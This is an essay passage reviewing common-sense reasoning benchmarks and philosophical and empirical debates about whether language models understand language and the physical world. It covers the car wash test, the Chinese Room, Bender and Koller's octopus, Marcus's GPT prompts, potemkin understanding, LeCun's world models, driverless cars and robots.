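SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations, meant to restore the gap between people and models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 questions with six options each, so guessing gives about 17%. According to the SimpleBench site in 2024, people could score over 90% while leading models scored under 50%. The nine people the team tested averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% on the site's leaderboard by November 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 81.9%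 in June 2026. In September Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company.

The test had therefore kept models below the human average for about two years. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, still puts people ahead, with Claude Fable the best model at 81.9%. Even on the September figure, Fable 5.1's lead of about three points is too small to put it above people, and the scores support a tie. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and a sample of 225 answers has a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

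In early 2026, one question drew more attention than any of these benchmarks: should someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres from home walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 said "walk", mostly because the distance was so short. Over ten attempts each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

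Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% gave the right answer, "drive". The others may have been clicking in a hurry, but if one wrong answer proved a lack of common sense, more than a quarter of these people would lack it. Ranking models by a single question also gives odd results. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right ten times out of ten, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on its first attempt, with the explanation that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

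Follow-up experiments suggest that the models had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a version of the question that put the car wash 100 metres away. It was wrong in all 20 trials. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right in 85% of trials. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%, so a missing fact was not the main problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the error "salience bias", in which the distance stated in the question outweighs the unstated need for the car. These models, like the agent that wrote plain text into a Word file, met Lenat's standard for common sense but not McCarthy's.

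With Jo's instructions alone, the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials, but when *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) placed the same instructions inside the longer prompts of a working product, the model was right in only 0–30% of trials. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* still recorded 22 answers for walking and 12 for driving, although these models included small ones such as GPT-5.4 Mini.

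*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of simple questions, measures consistency directly. A team at Google wrote its 544 elementary prompts in families of four, each made up of a question and three close variants. The top five models answer 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their scores fall to between 80.5% and 92.4% if a model has to be right on every attempt at every variant. The team kept only questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once, so ordinary simple questions would produce fewer errors. Only four of the 136 families are about common sense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

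Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test of what people infer from a picture at a glance. One item, a counterpart to the trophy and the suitcase, shows a long shelf of law books and asks whether two more would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But it supports one of the designers' points from 2022, that the facts about what fits inside what are the same in a sentence and in a picture, and a model that applies them in one may still fail to apply them in the other.

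## Understanding language

In his email to Davis, Hofstadter predicted that the Winograd schemas would bring no progress on understanding. Researchers use that word in at least three senses:

- **Competent use.** People who understand the word "haiku" in this sense can define it, write a haiku and tell one from other short poems, including poems they have never seen before.
- **Grounding.** People who know what "coconut" means can connect the word to actual coconuts, for example by picking one out of a pile of fruit.
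- **Conscious comprehension.** Reading a familiar language comes with an experience of grasping what the words mean, which is missing when the same reader looks at an unfamiliar script.

If understanding means competent use, anyone can test for it by observing behaviour, but it is circular to forecast that machines won't use language well until they understand it. If it means grounding, the forecast is that a system with no link between words and things will eventually go wrong, even in writing. This is more informative, and it could turn out to be false. If it means conscious comprehension, no forecast about behaviour follows unless somebody also argues that a machine without consciousness would act differently.

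### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), the philosopher John Searle asked whether a program could really understand, however well it performed. He was responding to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program with a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

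Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules to send back other symbols, which the people outside read as answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

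Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the core of the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He reasoned that programs work only on the shapes of symbols, or syntax, while human minds have contents, or semantics. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics, he argued, so a program alone is not enough for a mind. The Chinese room supports the premise about syntax. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the reasoning with a cake: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. His point was that running a program, like baking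 a cake, is a physical process with effects of its own.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But if someone asked him in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not be his own. The philosopher David Cole argues from such cases that any mind the program created would be distinct from Searle's, so Searle's ignorance doesn't show that nobody understands.

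Other critics concede that the room lacks understanding and propose a better machine. One proposal is a robot with cameras and arms, which could learn what a hamburger is by seeing one. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Another proposal is a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the same pattern in a network of water pipes and thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust this kind of intuition. They point out that someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but this doesn't disprove that light is an electromagnetic wave.

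Critics also ask how anyone knows that other people understand, if not from their behaviour. Searle said this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

Philosophers still disagree about these replies, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle them. Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. The thought experiment therefore allows a machine to converse, translate or answer questions as well as any person while understanding nothing, which is the opposite of a necessity claim. Anyone who cites the Chinese Room as a reason to expect language models to stall has the argument backwards. For the same reason, no achievement can refute it. Searle would expect even the best possible chatbot to have an understanding of "zero", if all it had was the right program. (He did not think that machines in general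 were incapable of understanding. He counted the brain as a machine, and allowed that people might build another with the same causal powers.)

As late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room argument because he thought the program it describes was so far off as to be science fiction. Language models have made such a program much less far-fetched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if these systems come to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding in Searle's sense will be undetectable and will add nothing to what people use language for. Searle could accept that it would be undetectable and still insist that there is a fact about whether a system understands.

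### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) claimed, as Searle had not, that a machine's lack of understanding would eventually show in what it writes. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. Understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i behind it.

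Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller strictly define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so its training data contains expressions (E) but never the matching intents (I). They conclude that it cannot learn meaning (M), the relation between the two, however much text it gets. This is a route claim about text-only training. They also make a necessity claim, that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its words to the world.

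They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" to anything, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail to pass as B at this point.

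They also proposed less dramatic tests. A model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but without any programs' inputs and outputs, should be unable to run a program. A model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs should be unable to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admitted that these tests were unfair, but their point was that the training data lacked the information needed to pass.

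Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2. They gave it a plea for help from someone facing a bear with only a few sticks, and let it write a survivalist's answer. None of its five continuations would have helped, including one that recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model in their strict sense.

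That last remark is the paper's clearest forecast, and it was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented it in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was larger than GPT-2 but still learned only by predicting text. The writer Gwern Branwen tried it on Bender and Koller's prompts, and it got the arithmetic right. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post about the debate, recounts that it also gave reasonable advice about the bear after some work on the wording.

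So at least one of Bender and Koller's claims had to be wrong. Either simple sums don't require a grasp of meaning, and the necessity claim fails for arithmetic, or GPT-3 had picked up some meaning from text alone, and the route claim fails. A defender could say that GPT-3 merely remembered that three plus five is eight, but would then be conceding that the sum doesn't require a grasp of meaning.

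Bender and Koller had already made the same choice about translation. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these systems ever matched those that learn from translations, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. They would still hold that learning from text alone does not lead to understanding. The designers of the Winograd schemas later made a similar choice.

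Bender responded to the GPT-3 results in the conference's online chat, saying that it didn't really matter whether the octopus could fool A. The story was meant to show what was missing from the octopus's input. Koller still held that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. This was consistent with the paper, which had claimed only that *some* test would expose such a system, a claim that no number of passed tests can refute.

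*To Dissect an Octopus* is sympathetic to Bender and Koller but raises two serious objections, one of them about the GPT-2 experiments. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that contains a cry about a bear is more likely to be a story than useful advice. Its silly answers could mean that it lacked knowledge or that the prompt failed to elicit it.

The other objection is that text contains more clues about the world than Bender and Koller allowed. Java programmers, for instance, write automatic checks stating that a function should return a certain value for a certain input. To predict the value at the end of such a line, a model has to work out what the program does, so learning to predict code can include learning to run it. Bender and Koller accepted that these checks carry meaning but thought developers would have to build the ability to recognise them into the model. According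 to the post, the checks have an obvious standard form, which a good learner could notice without help.

The post also describes an octopus that has worked out from text where every colour word falls on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool. The octopus doesn't know what "light" or "warm" is, but if it came ashore and A showed it a few examples, it could name lavender correctly at once. It would have learned most of the word's meaning underwater. On this view, grounding is still necessary, but very little might be enough.

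Bender and Koller have a reasonable answer about the bear. GPT-3 needed careful prompting, and it may have reproduced advice on wild animals that was almost certainly in its training text. They also cite evidence that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and that infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings show how children learn, but they are weaker evidence about a system trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

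Today's leading models do such sums easily and can give sensible advice about bears. But they are no longer language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with answers that a computer can check. Bender and Koller expressly allowed that a system might learn meaning from data that goes beyond form. Their route claim could therefore be true and still give no reason to expect today's systems to stall. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a broader claim, about what text can teach a machine about the physical world.)

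Michael and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked specialists in language technology whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. About 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Agreement rose to about two thirds for models that also learn from other data, such as images, so a sizeable minority thought the type of data mattered. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggested that the question is hard partly because there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. Neither the survey question nor this suggestion specifies anything that a model without understanding would fail to do.

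### Prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

Marcus tested GPT-2 more directly in a January 2020 essay, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He gave it the beginnings of simple passages and showed how badly it finished them. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* reproduces nine of the failures. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt described someone who grew up in Hamburg, GPT-2 wrote that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that such systems had no real sense of time, place or causality, and he took GPT-2 as a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

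GPT-3 avoided many of these errors, so Marcus and Davis looked for new ones. They published the results in August 2020, in an article whose subtitle said that the program "has no idea what it's talking about" (Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*). In its best-known example, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

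Marcus and Davis (2020) also released the full record, which is more mixed. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well without counting them.

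They ran most prompts at two settings, one that always picks the likeliest continuation and one that adds some randomness. The results often differed. GPT-3's answer was to saw the door at the first setting and, more sensibly, to take the table apart at the second. It described the grape juice as harmful at both. A single failure therefore shows that a model can get a question wrong, but not that it lacks the ability to get it right.

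In 2022 Alexander put the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. By his own marking, it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on strictness, and four and a half of the six from the GPT-3 article. It now counted three trophies and answered that the table's legs should come off. Alexander also tried similar questions in different words to check whether OpenAI had patched the published ones, and found no sign that it had.

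Some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans seldom tell each other they speak fluent English. When he asked for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

This was good evidence that larger models of the same general type could do what Marcus had found GPT-2 could not, but it was weaker than it appears from the scores. Alexander started from prompts that an earlier model had failed, and a model whose answers vary will get some of those right on a second try even if it hasn't improved. By then OpenAI had also begun training models to follow instructions, so size may not explain all of the gain.

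New failures were still easy to find. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, collected another set from a version of GPT-3 in May and June of that year. He called the set "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and said it represented most of what he had tried. Davis and Alexander tested similar models that year with differently chosen questions, and Davis found mostly errors while Alexander found mostly successes.

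Alexander said that none of this proved Marcus wrong about a deeper missing ability. If someone had stopped ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, from greeting people in the middle of a conversation, it would still have understood nothing. Marcus makes much the same point when he objects that fixing single prompts is not general competence. But then failures on those prompts were never good evidence that the ability was missing either. The suggestion that GPT-2's errors showed the approach was exhausted did turn out to be wrong.

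### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter doubted that the programs of the day were anywhere close to understanding, but he had never doubted that a machine could understand in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was among those who argued against Searle that the whole system in the Chinese Room might understand.

In a June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, Douglas Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 nonsensical questions with a colleague, David Bender. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. He concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

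About a year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought of machines that rival human intelligence as so distant that he didn't need to worry about them, and now he feared that they would soon overtake people. He was especially surprised by how they worked. He had long believed that deep thinking depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and he would not have expected it from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. (A chatbot does have a loop of another kind, since each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next.)

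He remained critical of AI, and at around the same time he complained in *The Atlantic* that a passage GPT-4 had written in his style was empty. But he had given up both his timetable and his belief about what thinking requires, and few sceptics have done so as openly.

### Potemkin understanding

More recently, researchers have tried to make "understanding" testable again by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake.

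Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each piece valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no human with a wrong interpretation could answer entirely correctly. If f is an interpretation a human might have, and it agrees with f\* on the keystone, then f = f\*. This inference fails for a model that can misunderstand in ways people don't, because the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call those other errors "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

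In the main test, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether an example fitted, producing an example, or editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

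The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the judgements right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 stand for pure guessing. The models therefore got about 27% of the judgements wrong. They failed 40% of the production and editing tasks, where the rate was not doubled.

In a further test, each model wrote an example and later judged whether its own example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so in under 2%. Mancoridis and colleagues take such contradictions as a sign that the models' concepts are incoherent. But incoherence can't fully explain the models' failures, because DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases yet failed 52% of the editing tasks, the joint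 worst result.

The weak point is the assumption that people who can define a concept understand it. Many students can recite a definition but can't apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this and recalculated the results with a stricter test of understanding that also required several correct judgements, but this helped only modestly. They didn't give the same tasks to people, and rely instead on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some tasks were harder than those examples, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, for which behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Without human scores for comparison, the results show a gap between defining and using a concept, but not that the gap is unique to machines.

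The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The method remains useful because anyone can repeat it on a new model to see whether the gap has closed. It measures competent use of concepts, not grounding or consciousness. Mancoridis and colleagues claim only that a high score on an exam written for people can't by itself show that a model has the concepts being tested. They don't forecast that models will stall until the gap closes.

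## Understanding the physical world

Bender and Koller argued that text alone cannot teach a machine what words mean. The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how physical objects behave. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told Google's James Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain. But he predicts that language models will not be those machines, and won't even match an animal's grasp of its surroundings.

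His argument runs as follows:

1. Babies learn how objects behave in their first months, mostly by watching and later by experimenting. Eight-month-olds in high chairs throw their toys on the floor again and again to see them fall. This knowledge is the basis of common sense.
2. Text contains very little of it.
3. People and animals use the knowledge as a world model. From the present state of the world and an action they are considering, they predict what will happen next, and they plan by comparing the predictions.
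4. Learning to predict words does not produce a world model, so language models cannot reach human or even animal intelligence.

The argument is that intelligence requires a world model and that predicting words cannot produce one. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave the example of driving beside a cliff. A person learning to drive knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge would end badly, but a program that learns by trial and error, with no world model, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out.

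LeCun supports the second step with a calculation he gives in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. Over that time, the two eyes together carry 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or a little over 10¹⁴, which is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

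But by these figures the child and the model have received about the same amount of data, so the calculation shows at most that vision supplies a lot of data quickly, not that text contains too little. LeCun still needs the separate claim that text leaves out what matters. Bytes are also a poor measure of what matters, because much of what an eye sends to the brain barely changes from one second to the next, although a defender could reply that this repetition makes regularities easy to find. Children born blind also develop common sense, so if experience is essential, touch, hearing and movement must be able to supply it.

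### Predicting without the details

LeCun had hoped for years that a machine could learn physics by predicting what comes next in a video. To his surprise, this kind of prediction worked much better for text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.

LeCun illustrates the difficulty with a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict in which direction, let alone the colour of every pixel as it falls. A system that has to predict all of this will use its capacity on details that nobody could get right. LeCun says he worked on the problem for over 15 years and essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict pixels.

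His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two parts that learn together. An encoder, E, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor, P, takes the summary of what has happened so far and works out the summary of what comes next. If x is the first part of a video, y the part that follows and a an action such as a robot's movement, training tries to make this error small:

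error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The system compares two summaries, so the encoder can leave out whatever the system can't predict. It could drop the direction of the pen's fall and keep the fact that the pen is no longer upright. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without including the positions of individual molecules.

The system can reach zero error without learning anything if the encoder gives every video the same summary, a failure researchers call collapse. They can prevent it by also training on pairs of unrelated images and making their summaries differ, but long summaries can differ in so many ways that this takes too many pairs. In 2022 LeCun was most excited about VICReg, a method that instead requires each number in the summary to vary from input to input and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another.

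A machine with a world model can plan. It predicts where several sequences of actions would lead, takes the first step of the best one, then observes the new situation and repeats the process. Engineers have planned the paths of rockets this way since the 1960s, using equations they wrote themselves. LeCun wants machines to learn world models for kitchens and factories, where nobody can write the equations.

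### The object on the table

In the 2022 interview LeCun also gave an example that anyone could check. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that even a text-trained model as powerful as a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this", because the information was "just not present in any text".

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It gave the right answer when people asked about the table, and newer models answer the question easily. The first ChatGPT is the fairer test because it had learned from text and from people's ratings of its answers, whereas current models also train on images. Most of its training text dated from before the interview, so it probably hadn't learned the fact from LeCun's own explanation.

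Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about translation, assuming that a machine could learn a fact from text only if somebody had stated it. People rarely write that objects move with tables, but they do write about coffee spilling when somebody bumps a desk, and about the trick of pulling a cloth out from under the plates. A system that has to predict many such passages can work out the rule behind them.

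LeCun's defence is that a right answer doesn't show understanding. He told Gamble that people are "biased towards attributing intelligence" to anything that speaks fluently. In the conversation with Manyika, he added that developers train models on common questions, but there are always unusual ones they haven't covered. When a user asks one of these, a system that had seemed brilliant may appear not to know something very basic.

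This is a reasonable point about understanding, and the car wash question supports it, since models that had the relevant facts still told people to walk. But it doesn't make LeCun's remark about the table correct. He had said that the information was missing from text, and whether or not a system trained on text understood the question, it could not have answered reliably unless the information was there.

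### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun now has a commercial interest in the argument. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His commercial interest doesn't explain his view, because he held it long before he founded the company.

At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo He-rim, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, 2026). He also said that nobody had built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. A Chinese report on the event, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), also includes these remarks.

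He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics. He told Gamble that reasoning in those two fields more or less consists of manipulating symbols. But he thinks they are "just never going to get there" on everyday matters that take a little common sense or planning.

LeCun's main claim has always been about acting in the physical world, and he was already using the driving examples before the table example failed. The 2022 interview opens by contrasting most teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a car that still can't drive properly after millions of hours of simulated practice. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, which covers a later conversation in March 2024, includes the teenager again, along with a ten-year-old who fills a dishwasher.

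Other parts of the argument did change. In 2022 he said that learning world models was the key to machines that can also reason, and that there was no need to worry about high-level reasoning until machines could do what cats do. He ranked basic physics first on the list of problems to solve and put whatever separates people from other animals at "number 634". Machines then learned to prove difficult theorems before they could do what cats do. The exception for symbols explains this, but he did not mention it in 2022.

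LeCun objects to the way language models are trained, as well as to their reliance on text. In 2022 he thought YouTube probably had enough raw data to teach a machine what a cat knows. Developers have since trained language models on images and video, usually by cutting the pictures into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun says this doesn't work very well because the models still try to predict every detail. He had worried about predicting pixels before, but his argument now rests mostly on that objection.

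LeCun has also been inconsistent about how much language models lack. He told Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that in Seoul he said they don't do so reliably. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because an agent that completes about half of its tasks in a simulated company is often right about what its next action will do. Those tasks included office work as well as programming. LeCun also told Gamble that a world model is the only way to build a reliable agent, and no agent is yet a counterexample.

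### Driverless cars

In 2022 LeCun said that "we don't have self driving cars". By 2024 he was making the narrower claim that there were no Level 5 cars, which is still true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in areas it has chosen and prepared for.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public record of such forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year and that others would not happen before a certain year. He never changes the original wording, and he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic once its date arrives or the event happens.

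His caution about cars compares well with the industry's promises. In his January 2025 scorecard, he reviewed a chart of forecasts about fully self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Every forecast whose date had passed was wrong. By his count, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had also promised the same milestone for the following year eleven years in a row.

But Brooks had also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo was running one in San Francisco by 2024. For cases like this he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened earlier than he predicted but with hidden human help. He argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input after the passenger had named a destination, while now it means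 one with an empty driver's seat, even though remote staff watch it and sometimes send instructions. He cites reports that they did so every one to two miles.

The complaint about the changed definition is fair, though anyone who bet on the plain wording would have lost. It also matters for LeCun's argument. The remote staff advise the car rather than steer it, for example by telling it to go around a truck because the truck isn't going to move. Predicting what the truck will do is the job of a world model, so in these cases people supply what LeCun says the machine lacks. The number of miles between interventions therefore measures the missing ability better than the number of cities with a service. Brooks has chosen the intervention rate as his key measure for the years to 2036, because it will determine whether the business makes a profit.

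Brooks also wrote that self-driving cars were not proving safer than human drivers. He cited crashes and investigations involving several companies, and noted that the industry's 70 million miles were under 1% of what Americans drive in a day. Waymo's published crash data, however, show fewer injuries per mile than for human drivers in the same cities.

The success of these taxis also shows a limit of the comparison with teenagers, who learn quickly because, as LeCun himself says, they have spent years watching the world. Waymo's cars needed far more practice, along with detailed maps and expensive sensors, but they now do most of the driving. A car can therefore drive passengers around San Francisco without a world model like a person's, though learning to drive in 20 hours may require one.

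### Robots

Robots fit LeCun's forecast better. He told Manyika that no current system comes close to an animal in understanding the physical world or planning in it, and nothing on sale can take over the chores of an ordinary household. Brooks's predictions about robots have held too. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. In March 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to work close to people without new kinds of mechanical systems. "Pathetic" is hard to score, but observers could agree on whether humanoids work safely among people.

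Brooks's reasons are partly mechanical, however, so he could be right about robots even if LeCun is wrong about world models. Having a person control the robot remotely is one way to separate the two explanations. The person has an excellent world model, so any remaining clumsiness comes from the body or the controls. Brooks describes a humanoid, controlled by a human operator, that shakily mixed drinks for guests at a party in March 2023. That is a single anecdote about an older machine, but it shows that better prediction wouldn't fix everything.

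Another explanation is a shortage of data. Language models had the internet to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of robot movements. Gamble explains that the best data come from people operating robots by hand, so the supply depends on the number of robots and the working hours of skilled operators. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't record which muscles or motors moved. The company Generalist has tried to get around this with roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensors while they do everyday tasks. If robots trained this way improve steadily, the problem was mostly data. LeCun's explanation would gain support if they kept failing in unfamiliar rooms while robots with a JEPA world model succeeded.

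Several companies agree with him that robots need world models but disagree that those models should avoid predicting pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. The robot maker 1X trains a model on internet video and then on footage from a person's point of view. The model predicts what should happen next, and a second model turns the prediction into movements. A convincing video is weak evidence of physical understanding, as Marcus and Davis have warned, because it only has to look right. Having a robot act on the prediction is a stricter test, because a wrong prediction can make it drop a cup.

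AMI Labs may not want to completely replace the vision-language-action models that most robot developers now use, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. In October 2026 the AMI researcher Quentin Garrido proposed combining such a model with a world model, and cited a study in which robots succeeded 70% of the time, as 김 reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (2026). A success rate alone is weak evidence of which method is better, because it depends so much on the tasks. But if the combination works best, LeCun will have been right that robots need a world model, though the methods he criticises will also have been part of the solution.

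### Moravec's paradox

The contrast LeCun draws between theorems and chores is much older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

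Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are bad at it. LeCun made a similar point in 2022 about chess and Go, where computers showed that the best human players were far from perfect. How impressive a task seems to people is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it will be for machines, and an AI proving a famous theorem is weak evidence that a robot will soon be able to load a dishwasher.
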